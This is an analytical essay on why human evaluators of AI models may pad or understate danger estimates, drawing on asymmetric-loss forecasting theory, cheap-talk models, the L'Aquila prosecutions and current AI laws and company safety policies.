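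If adding the stronger safeguards needlessly were as bad as omitting them when they were needed, a developer would add them only when a model was more likely than not to be over the threshold. Anthropic's rule could require them at a much lower probability, so it contains a margin. The size of the margin depends on how strong a case the company demands, and the policy doesn't express this as a probability. Google DeepMind goes further in one respect by applying some safeguards as a normal part of development, before a model reaches a critical level.

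Extra safeguards can protect against more kinds of error than the other margins. They may still help if the evaluators tested for the wrong threat or put the threshold in the wrong place. They are also easy to notice, because users run into them. But outsiders can't tell from the safeguards alone whether the developer believes the model is dangerous or merely failed to show that it is safe. A developer can avoid this confusion by publishing its estimate alongside the decision to add safeguards.

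Judging whether the extra protection is excessive also requires knowing how much risk the developer will accept. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining this. They point out that a company that doesn't state its risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also asks for a safety margin, but a margin is hard to assess unless the developer has said what it is measured from.

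### The precautionary principle

People often defend cautious estimates by appealing to the precautionary principle, which is a rule about how to act under uncertainty. The best-known version is in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on environment and development. It holds that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

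The principle doesn't determine what number to report. Evaluators who think there is a 16% chance that a model is over a threshold can report 16%, and a developer who accepts the principle can add safeguards on that basis. If the evaluators report 58% instead, they aren't following the principle any more faithfully. They are making a decision that belongs to the developer and hiding the uncertainty that the principle was meant to deal with.

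The precautionary principle doesn't determine how large a margin should be. Someone who accepts it could still think a 6x buffer is excessive because it delays useful medical research, while a person who rejects it and instead compares expected harms and benefits could want a larger buffer if they thought the harm would be bad enough.

### Two margins for the same risk

Different teams or organisations may be responsible for evaluating a model, writing the policy and choosing the safeguards. Suppose an outside team evaluates a model for a developer that uses a 6x buffer. The team believes the model is 8x below the level of concern. But training will continue for months, and nobody has told the team that the buffer already allows for this, so it reports 4x to be safe. The developer sees that 4x is inside its buffer and pauses training.

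If the team had reported 8x, training would have continued. The pause might still be the right decision, but nobody decided that the risk of growth between evaluations justified so much caution. The team allowed for that risk in its report and the developer did so again in its rule, and neither could see the other's allowance.

Two allowances in the same decision don't always overlap. Google's cautious evaluations allow for people who are better at elicitation, while its alert thresholds allow for progress between assessments, so Google has a reason to use both. The outside team and the developer could have discovered that their allowances overlapped by telling each other what each one was for.

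Without that conversation, the developer and the evaluators could also end up with no margin at all. A developer that suspects evaluators always exaggerate might remove its own margin, while the evaluators, assuming that margin is still there, might report their best estimate without adding one.

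## Why unequal penalties lead to padded reports, and when a reader can undo the padding

Evaluators can pad a report without intending to deceive anyone. If they expect a larger penalty for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it, the report that minimizes their expected penalty is usually higher than their best estimate. Economists call such unequal penalties an asymmetric loss and have studied their effect on forecasts since the 1960s.

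In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, first published in 1969, Granger (2001) objected to the usual assumption that a forecaster's costs rise with the square of the error. Under that assumption, an overestimate costs as much as an equal underestimate, but in economics and management one often costs more than the other. Granger suggested that forecasters allow for this by adding a fixed amount to their predictions.

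Researchers had often treated persistent errors in one direction as a sign that forecasters were irrational. Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, replied that a rational forecaster who faces unequal penalties will make such errors on purpose. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) later showed in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that the standard tests have little ability to distinguish the two explanations. Researchers therefore need other methods to infer a forecaster's loss ratio from past errors.

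### Linear penalties

Suppose evaluators pay a penalty of a for each point by which they underestimate a model's uplift and b for each point by which they overestimate it. Their loss ratio is then a/b. They are considering a report of r points, and they think the true uplift is below r with probability F(r). If they raise the report slightly, they pay b more per point when the truth is below r and a less per point when it is above. They should keep raising the report until the expected cost of going higher equals the expected saving:

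b × F(r) = a × (1 − F(r)), which gives F(r) = a/(a + b)

The best report is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of the evaluators' belief. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive this result in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* and point out that it doesn't require a normal distribution. If the two penalties are equal, the best report is the median.

In the running example, the evaluators' best estimate of uplift is 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is 15. If the penalty for underestimating is nine times the penalty for overestimating by the same amount, the evaluators minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 90th percentile. In a normal distribution this is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so they report 10 + 1.28 × 5 = 16.4 points. This is above the threshold, although the evaluators think there is only a 16% chance that the true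 uplift exceeds it.

They have a strong incentive to pad the report. With a = 9 and b = 1, they expect a penalty of 20 if they report 10 points and 8.8 if they report 16.4. Any loss ratio a/b above about 5.3 would put the report over the threshold.

| Loss ratio | Best report | Standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Median | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 75th percentile | 13.4 | 16.7 |
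| 9 | 90th percentile | 16.4 | 22.8 |
| 19 | 95th percentile | 18.2 | 26.4 |

Such a forecast, which Christoffersen and Diebold call "optimal", is optimal only for whoever bears the penalties. An engineer choosing the height of a dam should build it well above the expected flood, because the height is a decision and nobody will mistake it for a forecast, whereas a developer can easily mistake a report of 16.4 points for a forecast.

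### More danger or more uncertainty

When the standard deviation rises from 5 to 10, the best report at a loss ratio of 9 rises from 16.4 to 22.8 points. The evaluators' best estimate hasn't changed, but they are less sure of it. Someone who sees only the report can't tell whether the evaluators have become less certain or have found that the model is more dangerous.

The same confusion can occur in reverse. Suppose the developer pays for a trial with four times as many participants, which halves the standard deviation from 10 to 5 if all of the uncertainty is chance variation. If the new data confirm the best estimate of 10, the reported figure falls from 22.8 to 16.4. The developer may conclude that the larger trial showed the model to be safer, when it only measured the same uplift more precisely.

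Quite different beliefs can also lead to the same report. All three of these teams have a loss ratio of 9 and would report 16.4 points:

| Best estimate | Standard deviation | Report | Chance of being above 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10 | 16.4 | 13% |
| 10 | 5 | 16.4 | 16% |
| 15.1 | 1 | 16.4 | 54% |

Granger's fixed addition would avoid some of this confusion, since a reader who knew its size could subtract it. But it suits a forecaster only while the uncertainty stays about the same. Christoffersen and Diebold compared adjusting the padding to the current uncertainty, always adding the amount that suits average uncertainty, and adding nothing. Adjusting the padding always does best, but in calm periods adding nothing can be better than adding the fixed amount.

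For example, adding 6.4 points is right when the standard deviation is 5. If evaluators add the same amount when the standard deviation is 1, their expected penalty is 6.4, compared with 4.0 for adding nothing and 1.8 for reporting the 90th percentile. So evaluators who respond to their incentives will vary the padding from one model to the next, which makes the padding harder for readers to undo.

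### When large underestimates are much worse

With linear penalties, the penalty for underestimating by 20 points is twice the penalty for underestimating by 10. That seems too mild for catastrophes, where a large underestimate might leave a developer without any of the safeguards it needs. Hal Varian proposed a different penalty in a 1975 paper on valuing real estate. It is known as LINEX because it rises roughly linearly for errors in one direction and exponentially for errors in the other.

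Let x be the true value minus the report, so that x is positive for an underestimate. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, the LINEX penalty is

e^(αx) − αx − 1

where a larger α makes the penalties more lopsided. No single loss ratio describes this schedule. With α = 0.5, underestimating by 1 point costs 1.4 times as much as overestimating by 1 point. For errors of 5 points the ratio is 5.5, and for errors of 10 points it is about 36.

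To find the best report r, take the average penalty over everything the evaluators think the true value y might be, and set its derivative with respect to r to zero. This gives

e^(αr) = E[e^(αy)]

where E means the average over their belief. If the belief is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the right-hand side equals e^(αm + α²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by α gives

r = m + αs²/2

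(Zellner measures the error as the report minus the truth, so in his version the last term has a minus sign.) The padding is proportional to the variance, the square of the standard deviation. With α = 0.5, evaluators in the running example report 16.25 points, close to their report under linear penalties. But if the standard deviation doubles to 10, the padding quadruples and they report 35 points, though their best estimate is still 10.

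Statisticians like the ordinary regression forecast because, among unbiased forecasts, it varies the least around the truth. Zellner shows that under LINEX penalties, adding or subtracting the right amount lowers the expected penalty whatever the regression's true parameters are, so a forecaster who knows the penalties has no reason to use the unbiased forecast.

### Where the simple pattern fails

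Padding grows steadily with uncertainty when beliefs are normally distributed, but beliefs about damage are often skewed. In the earlier example, evaluators think a cyberattack would cost $1 million with 90% probability and $100 million with 10% probability. With linear penalties and a loss ratio of 8, their best report is $1 million, far below the mean of $10.9 million. At a loss ratio of 10, it is $100 million. Heavy penalties for underestimates can therefore still leave a report below the mean, and a small change in the penalties can multiply the report by 100.

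Under a LINEX penalty, there may be no best report. If a belief about damage has a long enough upper tail, as the common lognormal distribution does, the average of e^(αy) is infinite. Every finite report then has an infinite expected penalty, and the evaluators can always justify a higher report.

The best padding can also shrink as forecasters look further ahead, even though they would normally be less certain. Aretz and Peel (2013), in *An example of an optimal forecast exhibiting decreasing bias*, construct such a case for a central bank with an inflation target, using forecast errors that aren't normally distributed. So a reader can't assume that a more heavily padded report always comes from a less certain evaluator.

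### Padding a probability

Evaluators who report a probability face the same incentive. Under Brier's rule, they do best to report what they believe. Now suppose that whoever grades them multiplies the penalty by w when the event happens, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Evaluators who believe the probability is p and report q expect a penalty of

wp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

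The derivative with respect to q is zero when (1 − p)q = wp(1 − q), so the best report is

q = wp/(wp + 1 − p)

The odds in the best report are w times the odds the evaluators believe, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If w = 9 and the evaluators believe the probability is 5%, their odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 19, so they report 32%.

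| Belief | Report at w = 3 | Report at w = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 16% | 36% | 63% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that, in general, if graders multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters do best to multiply each outcome's probability by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 1.

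Lerch and colleagues focus especially on graders who pay attention only after a disaster, which gives every other outcome a weight of zero. False alarms then carry no penalty, so forecasters do best to predict disaster every time. One of their examples is the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people in 2009. Three years later, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter, although a higher court eventually acquitted the scientists.

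Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 10,000 simulated forecasts. One forecaster uses all the available information correctly, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of that forecaster's predictions. Over all cases, the first forecaster misses by 0.64 on average and the extremist by 2.51. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's average miss is smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35, so someone who reviewed only those cases would promote the worse forecaster.

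Graders can emphasize dangerous outcomes without encouraging exaggeration if they choose the weights before they know what happened. They could, for instance, ask for the probability that uplift exceeds 5 points, 10 points and 15 points, and multiply the Brier penalty for the 15-point question by nine whether or not uplift exceeds 15. Multiplying both possible penalties by the same number doesn't change which report is best. When Lerch and colleagues apply a score of this kind, weighted toward high values, to their simulation, the extremist's penalty is about 30 times the other forecaster's.

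This approach has drawbacks. If graders give no weight to questions below a certain level, they can't tell apart two forecasters who disagree only about those questions. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) adds that some ways of choosing the weights still produce an improper score, and that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters may change when graders change the weights. In experiments by Lerch and colleagues, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary scores at detecting bad forecasts.

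Real forecasters may pad their probabilities less uniformly than the formula implies. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 US locations. Overall, the channel overstated the chance of rain or snow, particularly from April to September. Unequal blame could explain this, as it could for the forecasters Brier checked. But even a modest fixed weight of w = 2 would lead forecasters to report a 50% chance as 67%. The channel's near-term forecasts were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, and poorly calibrated below 30% and above 90%. If unequal blame is part of the cause, its weight must depend on the forecast.

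### When a reader can undo the padding

A reader who knows w can recover the evaluators' actual belief from a padded probability by dividing its odds by w. The report of 32% has odds of 9 to 19. Dividing by 9 gives 1 to 19, which is the evaluators' actual belief of 5%. Padding loses no information here because each belief leads to a different report and the reader knows w.

Without the key, the reader has to guess. Someone who assumes w = 3 will infer a belief of about 14% from the same report, nearly three times the true figure. A reader who takes the report at face value will be off by a factor of more than six. Different readers may draw different conclusions from one report, and each may think they have allowed sensibly for the evaluators' caution.

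Padding also distorts comparisons between evaluators. Suppose one team believes 5% for its model but reports 32% because it has w = 9, while another believes 20% and reports 20% because it faces equal penalties. A reader who doesn't know that the penalties differ will rank the two models in the wrong order.

When reports are rounded, even a reader who knows w has trouble distinguishing large risks. At w = 9, every belief between 88% and 95% leads to a report that rounds to 99%. The reader can still distinguish small risks, because padding spreads those reports out. Beliefs of 1% and 2%, for example, become 8% and 16%.

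For a quantity such as uplift, a reader needs to know both the penalties and the standard deviation to undo the padding. A reader who knows that the loss ratio is 9 can work out that 16.4 points is a 90th percentile, so mean + 1.28 × standard deviation = 16.4, but this equation has two unknowns. If the reader also knows that the standard deviation is 5, they can subtract 1.28 × 5 = 6.4 to recover the mean of 10. With LINEX penalties, the reader needs α and the standard deviation, and an error in the standard deviation matters more because the formula squares it.

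*Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive* (Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting, 2015) shows that past forecasts and their outcomes can reveal which quantile a forecaster tends to report, if there are enough of them and the forecaster uses information well. These data alone can never reveal the forecaster's exact penalties, because many penalty schedules lead to the same best report. But a reader who knows that a number is a 90th percentile doesn't need to know why the evaluators chose it.

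The quantile may not stay the same, however. Schmidt and colleagues found that forecasters of economic growth at the US Federal Reserve and of London rainfall at a European weather centre tended to exaggerate when they expected an extreme value. A reader who estimated the padding from ordinary periods would subtract the wrong amount in the periods that matter most.

### Exaggerating to influence the reader

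In the theory so far, evaluators care about how their report compares with the truth. They may care instead about what readers do with it. Evaluators who think a developer takes too many risks might exaggerate to get stronger safeguards, and a developer who expects this will discount their reports.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then decides what to do. The two want somewhat different things, and both know it. Exaggerating carries no penalty in itself, so economists call the messages "cheap talk".

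Suppose danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 100 and every level is equally likely beforehand. The evaluators always want the developer to act as if the danger were 5 points higher than it is, and each side's loss rises with the square of the gap between the developer's response and the response that side wants. If the developer believed exact reports, the evaluators would add 5 points. If the developer subtracted 5, the evaluators would add 10, and so on. The developer therefore can't learn the exact danger level from the reported number.

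Sobel and Crawford prove that the evaluators can still convey roughly how dangerous the model is by indicating which of several ranges it falls into. These numbers allow at most three ranges: 0 to 13, 13 to 47 and 47 to 100. Evaluators have a reason to name the right range because naming a higher one would increase the developer's response by more than they want. For example, evaluators who believe the danger is 40 would like the developer to act as if it were 45. The developer acts as if the danger were 30 when told the middle range and 73 when told the top range, so the honest report gets a response closer to 45.

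The ranges are wider at the top, so the developer learns least about the most dangerous models. If the evaluators wanted a response 10 points too high, there would be only two ranges, with a boundary at 30. At 25 points or more, the developer would learn nothing from any message. In all of these cases the developer isn't misled on average, but the evaluators' motive causes information to be lost, which harms the evaluators as well as the developer.

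*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies senders whose audience includes both trusting and suspicious readers, with stock analysts as the main example. In the simplest version, the sender wants the average response to be b points above the truth. If a share s of the readers is trusting, the sender overstates by b/s.

For example, evaluators who believe uplift is 10 points might want readers to respond, on average, as if it were 12. If a quarter of readers are trusting, the evaluators report 18 points. The trusting readers believe 18, the others work back to 10, and the average is 12. If only a tenth are trusting, the evaluators have to report 30 points to get the same average. As more readers learn to discount the reports, the evaluators exaggerate more, which further misleads the readers who still trust them.

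This result depends on suspicious readers knowing both the evaluators' motive and the share of trusting readers, which is a lot to know. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, find that the sender's message is more precise when some readers are trusting than when all are suspicious. A wild exaggeration can push trusting readers further than the sender wants, which gives the sender a reason to hold back.

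### Running out of room at the top

The evaluators in the last example could always report a higher number, but many scales have a maximum. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyzes such a scale and assumes that misreporting hurts the sender in some way, such as through a guilty conscience or a fine if an auditor notices. Evaluators inflate their reports on less dangerous cases, but a suspicious reader can decode them. Reports on the most dangerous cases bunch together at the top of the scale, because evaluators have to inflate each report to distinguish it from the inflated reports on lesser dangers, and eventually they reach the maximum.

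Suppose, on the same scale from 0 to 100, that the evaluators want a response 10 points too high. Assume also that they dislike a misreport of a given size as much as a response that misses their ideal by the same amount. By Kartik's formulas, evaluators who believe the danger is 50 report about 60, and all those who believe it is above 86 report 100. A developer who sees 60 can subtract 10 to recover the belief, but one who sees 100 can tell only that the belief is between 86 and 100.

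If the penalty for misreporting were a quarter as large, evaluators whose honest estimate is 50 would report about 85, and everyone with an estimate above 62 would report 100. A larger penalty shrinks the group that reports 100, but Kartik proves that no finite penalty eliminates it.

An evaluator can't easily avoid this problem by reporting honestly, because readers who expect padding will discount an honest report too. For example, a reader who assumes the probability was padded with w = 9 will turn an honest report of 5% into 0.6%. So besides getting the number right, an honest evaluator has to convince readers that it isn't padded.

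### What this implies for capability tiers

AI developers often report a tier, such as OpenAI's "High", instead of a number. None of these economists wrote about AI evaluations, so applying their results to tiers is an inference that assumes evaluators have a motive to exaggerate.

Suppose a policy divides the scale from 0 to 100 into three equal tiers, and the developer responds to each tier as if the danger were in the middle of it. Evaluators who want a response 5 points too high will move a model up a tier if they believe it is less than 5 points below the next tier. The top tier then contains models that they believe to be anywhere from 62 to 100, instead of 67 to 100. If they wanted a response 20 points too high, that range would start at 47 and cover more than half the scale.

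A developer who knew how much the evaluators exaggerate could convert a padded probability of 32% back to 5%, but a rating of "High" has no number to convert. The developer could work out where the thresholds between tiers had moved, but still couldn't tell which models in the top tier belonged there. Padding also puts models in the top tier sooner, and once one is there, evaluators can't use the tiers to report that its successor is more dangerous.

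Bunching is hard to recognize from the labels alone. OpenAI might have rated all three GPT-5.6 models High because they had similar abilities, because the tier is wide, or because the company was cautious. The test scores behind the labels would help a reader distinguish between these explanations.

Tiers also limit exaggeration. Adding a few points always changes a numerical estimate, but it changes a tier only when the model is already close to the line. To move a model that is far below the line, evaluators would have to exaggerate so much that anyone with access to the test results could probably tell.

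## Whether evaluators of AI models face such penalties

Unequal penalties can explain padded reports only if evaluators actually face them. To conclude that evaluators of AI models overstate danger for this reason, one has to accept four premises:

- Events usually expose an underestimate of danger but not an overestimate, because the safeguards that follow an overestimate remove the evidence that it was wrong.
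- The penalty for an exposed mistake falls on the evaluator.
- The evaluator has enough discretion to change the reported number.
- No stronger pressure pushes the number down.

AI evaluation is too new to have much of a record of exposed mistakes, so the best evidence about exposure and blame comes from other fields, such as earthquake warnings and military intelligence. The argument's last premise is its weakest, because declaring a model dangerous can be very expensive for the company that built it.

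### Which mistakes come to light

Suppose evaluators report that a model could help novices build a weapon, and the developer adds safeguards. If nobody then builds a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been much help. But if the evaluators report that the model is harmless and somebody uses it to build a weapon, everyone will know they were wrong.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated the third tier of safeguards in its policy, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from novices making chemical or biological weapons was low. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the company's current policy, describes what followed. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If the company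 had been too cautious, nothing had shown it. Anthropic had claimed only that it couldn't rule the danger out, and later evidence can hardly prove such a claim wrong.

People do discover overestimates when they can check the claim directly. Researchers can test whether a model has an ability by running it without its safeguards, but they can't test a stated 2% chance of catastrophe this way. So the premise is more plausible for probabilities of disaster than for measurements of ability.

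### Who paid for the mistake at L'Aquila

The L'Aquila prosecution is the best-known case of experts facing penalties for missing a danger. On March 31, 2009, six days before the earthquake, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department convened a meeting of experts to assess a series of small tremors. Prosecutors later accused seven participants of assessing the risk inadequately and falsely reassuring the public. According to Eos, the charges covered 29 of the more than 300 deaths. *The dark side of risk and crisis communication* (Scolobig, 2015) explains that survivors and relatives blamed official reassurance for the victims' failure to take their usual precautions.

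In October 2012 the court sentenced all seven to six years in prison and ordered them to pay large sums in compensation. An appeal court cleared the six scientists in November 2014, and a year later the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, made the acquittals final, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. The seventh defendant was Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Civil Protection. The appeal court cut his sentence to two years, and the Court of Cassation upheld his conviction, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

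Lucy Jones, a science adviser at the US Geological Survey, told Physics World that the appeal court's result seemed appropriate to her because De Bernardinis had publicly played down the risk. On her reading, the courts ended up punishing a public reassurance and not a scientific assessment. But the scientists had spent two years under a six-year sentence, and other experts could reasonably fear the same, whatever the final outcome.

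Scolobig describes similar cases. An Italian court sentenced the mayor of Sarno to five years because he hadn't ordered an evacuation before the 1998 landslides. A French mayor received four years after a 2010 storm flooded houses in an area known to be dangerous, and one of his advisers went on trial for failing to alert him to the storm. Each prosecution followed a missed danger, but Scolobig chose these cases to illustrate legal conflicts over disasters, so they can't show how often a missed warning leads to prosecution.

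Italians have also blamed officials for false alarms. In January 1985, a televised earthquake alert sent people in the Garfagnana, in Tuscany, out of their homes, but no earthquake came. Civil Protection was accused of causing needless alarm, according to Blitz Quotidiano (2013).

### Did Italian experts start to over-warn?

On January 31, 2013, three months after the L'Aquila convictions, the Garfagnana had another false alarm. After a week of tremors, one mayor evacuated a town centre, and the fear spread to neighbouring towns. Local authorities emptied hospitals and care homes and advised thousands of people to sleep in cars or schools, and everyone went home the next day.

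The head of Civil Protection blamed the L'Aquila verdict. In the BBC's *Why evacuate for an earthquake no-one can feel?* (2013), his spokesperson, Francesca Maffini, said that scientists who put a risk between zero and 40% would now report 40%, "even if they think it's closer to zero", and called this perfectly understandable. That would be padding, but she was describing other people's motives and gave no example of a scientist's private estimate.

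Stefano Gresta, the president of Italy's geophysics institute, thought the failure that night was in how the different levels of decision-makers had passed on the scientists' message. He agreed that the convictions had had a big impact, but the impact he described was different. Scientists, he said, had become more aware that they must confine themselves to their results and interpretations. Experts who do this say less than they otherwise would, rather than exaggerating.

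The day after the verdict, the president of the national risk commission, two other members and a senior Civil Protection official resigned, saying they could no longer do their jobs effectively (Claims Journal, *Italy Disaster Experts Quit Over Quake Trial*, 2012).

Numbers exist for an earlier Italian prosecution. In 2006, forecasters missed a storm that killed people in the province of Vibo Valentia, and the trial of the officials responsible lasted more than three years. Altamura, Ferraris and colleagues (2011), in *The legal status of Uncertainty*, compared Italy's weather alerts with the number of events in which at least one gauge recorded 50 mm of rain in an hour:

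| Year | Alerts | Heavy-rain events | Share of alerts counted as false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 54 | 34 | 37% |
| 2007 | 49 | 9 | 82% |
| 2008 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| 2009 | 131 | 46 | 65% |

Between 2006 and 2009, alerts rose by 143% and heavy-rain events by 35%. Altamura and colleagues attribute the difference to officials protecting themselves from prosecution. Scolobig agrees, and adds that officials stopped using their own judgement and issued an alert whenever forecast rainfall passed a fixed threshold.

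The figures are weaker than they look. The share of false alerts was highest in 2007, when officials issued the fewest alerts, because there was so little heavy rain that year. It fell in each of the next two years. The calculation also assumes that every heavy-rain event had an alert, so it can't reveal missed storms. Italy's regions had taken full control of alerts only in September 2005, and officials may simply have been learning to use the system. Altamura and colleagues acknowledge that a four-year series isn't robust.

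Even if fear of prosecution did cause the increase, it needn't have changed anyone's estimate, because an alert also depends on how likely a storm must be before officials decide to warn. Officials who once warned the public at a 50% chance of a dangerous storm may have begun to warn at 25%, while forecasting as honestly as before. They would then have added a precautionary margin to the decision, where others could see it.

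### Blame in both directions

The penalties don't always favour overstatement. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blamed US intelligence agencies for missing the September 11 attacks by failing to connect pieces of evidence, and then for seeing too many connections when they asserted that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq overestimate came to light because there turned out to be no weapons.

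Tetlock and Mellers call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. It then raises more false alarms, gets a reputation for them and raises the threshold again, which makes another miss more likely.

To see why this doesn't help, suppose analysts score countries for signs of instability. Stable countries score 0 on average and unstable ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The analysts can choose where to set the bar, but every choice has a price:

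| Warn above a score of | Unstable countries caught | False alarms among stable countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% |

Moving the bar reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Only better evidence or better judgement can reduce both, by separating the two groups' scores more clearly. Tetlock and Mellers warn that the blame cycle may instead push agencies to obscure their records so that critics have less to attack.

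If AI evaluators face this kind of cycle, their reports will probably overstate risk after some scandals and understate it after others. Subtracting the same margin from every report would then make some of them less accurate. Consistent overstatement requires one kind of error to be penalized more heavily for years, as it was for Canadian budget forecasters under a no-deficit rule.

Accountability for results can also improve forecasts. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They found long-term benefits from holding forecasters responsible for outcomes, contrary to warnings in earlier research. Public inquiries usually follow disasters, but a tournament can score every forecast, including those that were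 too high.

### What the law penalizes

Current AI laws don't single out understatement. California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) forbids AI developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. A developer could violate either law by exaggerating a danger or by hiding one.

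Both laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest estimate that turns out to be too low is therefore not an offence if the developer had reasonable grounds for it. Evaluators who believe a risk is 5% but report 32% as their best estimate would find it harder to claim good faith, although prosecutors are much more likely to investigate after a disaster than after an unnecessary safeguard.

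The American penalties are small for companies this large. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). California legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million when amending their bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

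Fines can be much larger in the EU. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which again covers both overestimates and underestimates.

These penalties all fall on the company. An employee who underestimates a danger may lose their job or reputation, but these provisions don't fine the employee or an outside evaluator who makes the same mistake.

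The American laws may even discourage developers from reporting danger. New York can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues note that California can too. The safeguards a developer promised for a capability threshold become duties that a state can enforce only once the developer declares that a model has crossed that threshold.

### How much freedom evaluators have

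Evaluators can't change a raw test score much without falsifying it, but they have a lot of freedom in deciding what it implies. Stelling and colleagues reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most qualify significant actions, including pauses in development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice if a conclusion didn't match the evidence.

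Evaluators have less room for caution or leniency when they set a rule in advance, as Amazon's did. Amazon's evaluators could still have built either into the rule, but they couldn't adjust it for a model whose results alarmed them.

Discretion is as useful for reporting less danger as for reporting more, so readers can't tell from discretion alone which way a report is likely to be wrong.

### Pressure to find less danger

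The best evidence of pressure on AI evaluators suggests that it pushes them to understate a model's capabilities. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause development or deployment if a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, reports that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic itself gave this incentive as one of its reasons for changing the policy, and Williams and Freund largely accept that reasoning, so their analysis isn't independent confirmation.

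In Karnofsky's firsthand account, the higher thresholds, for weapons and for automating AI research, would have required Anthropic to protect its models against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. Declaring one of these thresholds crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he expected little public benefit from it. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track.

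He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. He had argued for about a year that the company should replace the old policy, so he had a reason to stress its faults, and he was unlikely to be neutral about his colleagues' judgement. But his admission that the company's risk assessments were under pressure is more credible, because a company gains little from an employee saying so.

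Anthropic had behaved differently at the lower threshold in May 2025, when it added safeguards without proof that its model was dangerous. Those safeguards were difficult but achievable, and nobody had to stop training models. The contrast suggests that the consequences of crossing a threshold matter at least as much as the evaluators' fear of missing a danger. In the running example, where the best estimate of uplift is 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, evaluators who lose three times as much by overestimating as by underestimating would do best to report 6.6 points.

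Competition adds to the pressure. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. A developer that delays a model because of a false alarm may lose customers within weeks, while a missed danger may never cause harm, or may cause harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

Weak elicitation also lowers reported danger, even when evaluators report their scores honestly. Better tools and repeated attempts, which raised GPT-4 Turbo's score sharply, take time and money, and an evaluator whose employer would welcome a low score has less reason to keep trying after getting one.

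In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the implied commitment to pause and began publishing regular reports on the overall level of risk. Karnofsky expects people to be more honest in these reports because a bad finding no longer has such drastic consequences for the company. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that the company still assesses its own risks, since the new policy guarantees independent review only in narrow circumstances.

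### How the pressure depends on the role

The penalties differ so much between kinds of evaluators that a single assumption about "evaluator bias" would be wrong for many of them. The directions in this table are inferences from each role's incentives, since nobody has measured the biases themselves:

| Role | Cost of missing a danger | Cost of a false alarm | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|
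| Developer's own team | Damage to the company's reputation, possible fines | Delay, lost sales or a pause | Down if the threshold triggers costly duties |
| Paid outside evaluator | Loss of public credibility | Loss of access or future work | Down if the developer chooses who evaluates |
| Embedded assessor | Blame for missing what they had the access to see | Strained relations with the people they work beside | Unclear |
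| Government institute | A public inquiry | Complaints from industry, a reputation for crying wolf | Up, especially after a disaster |

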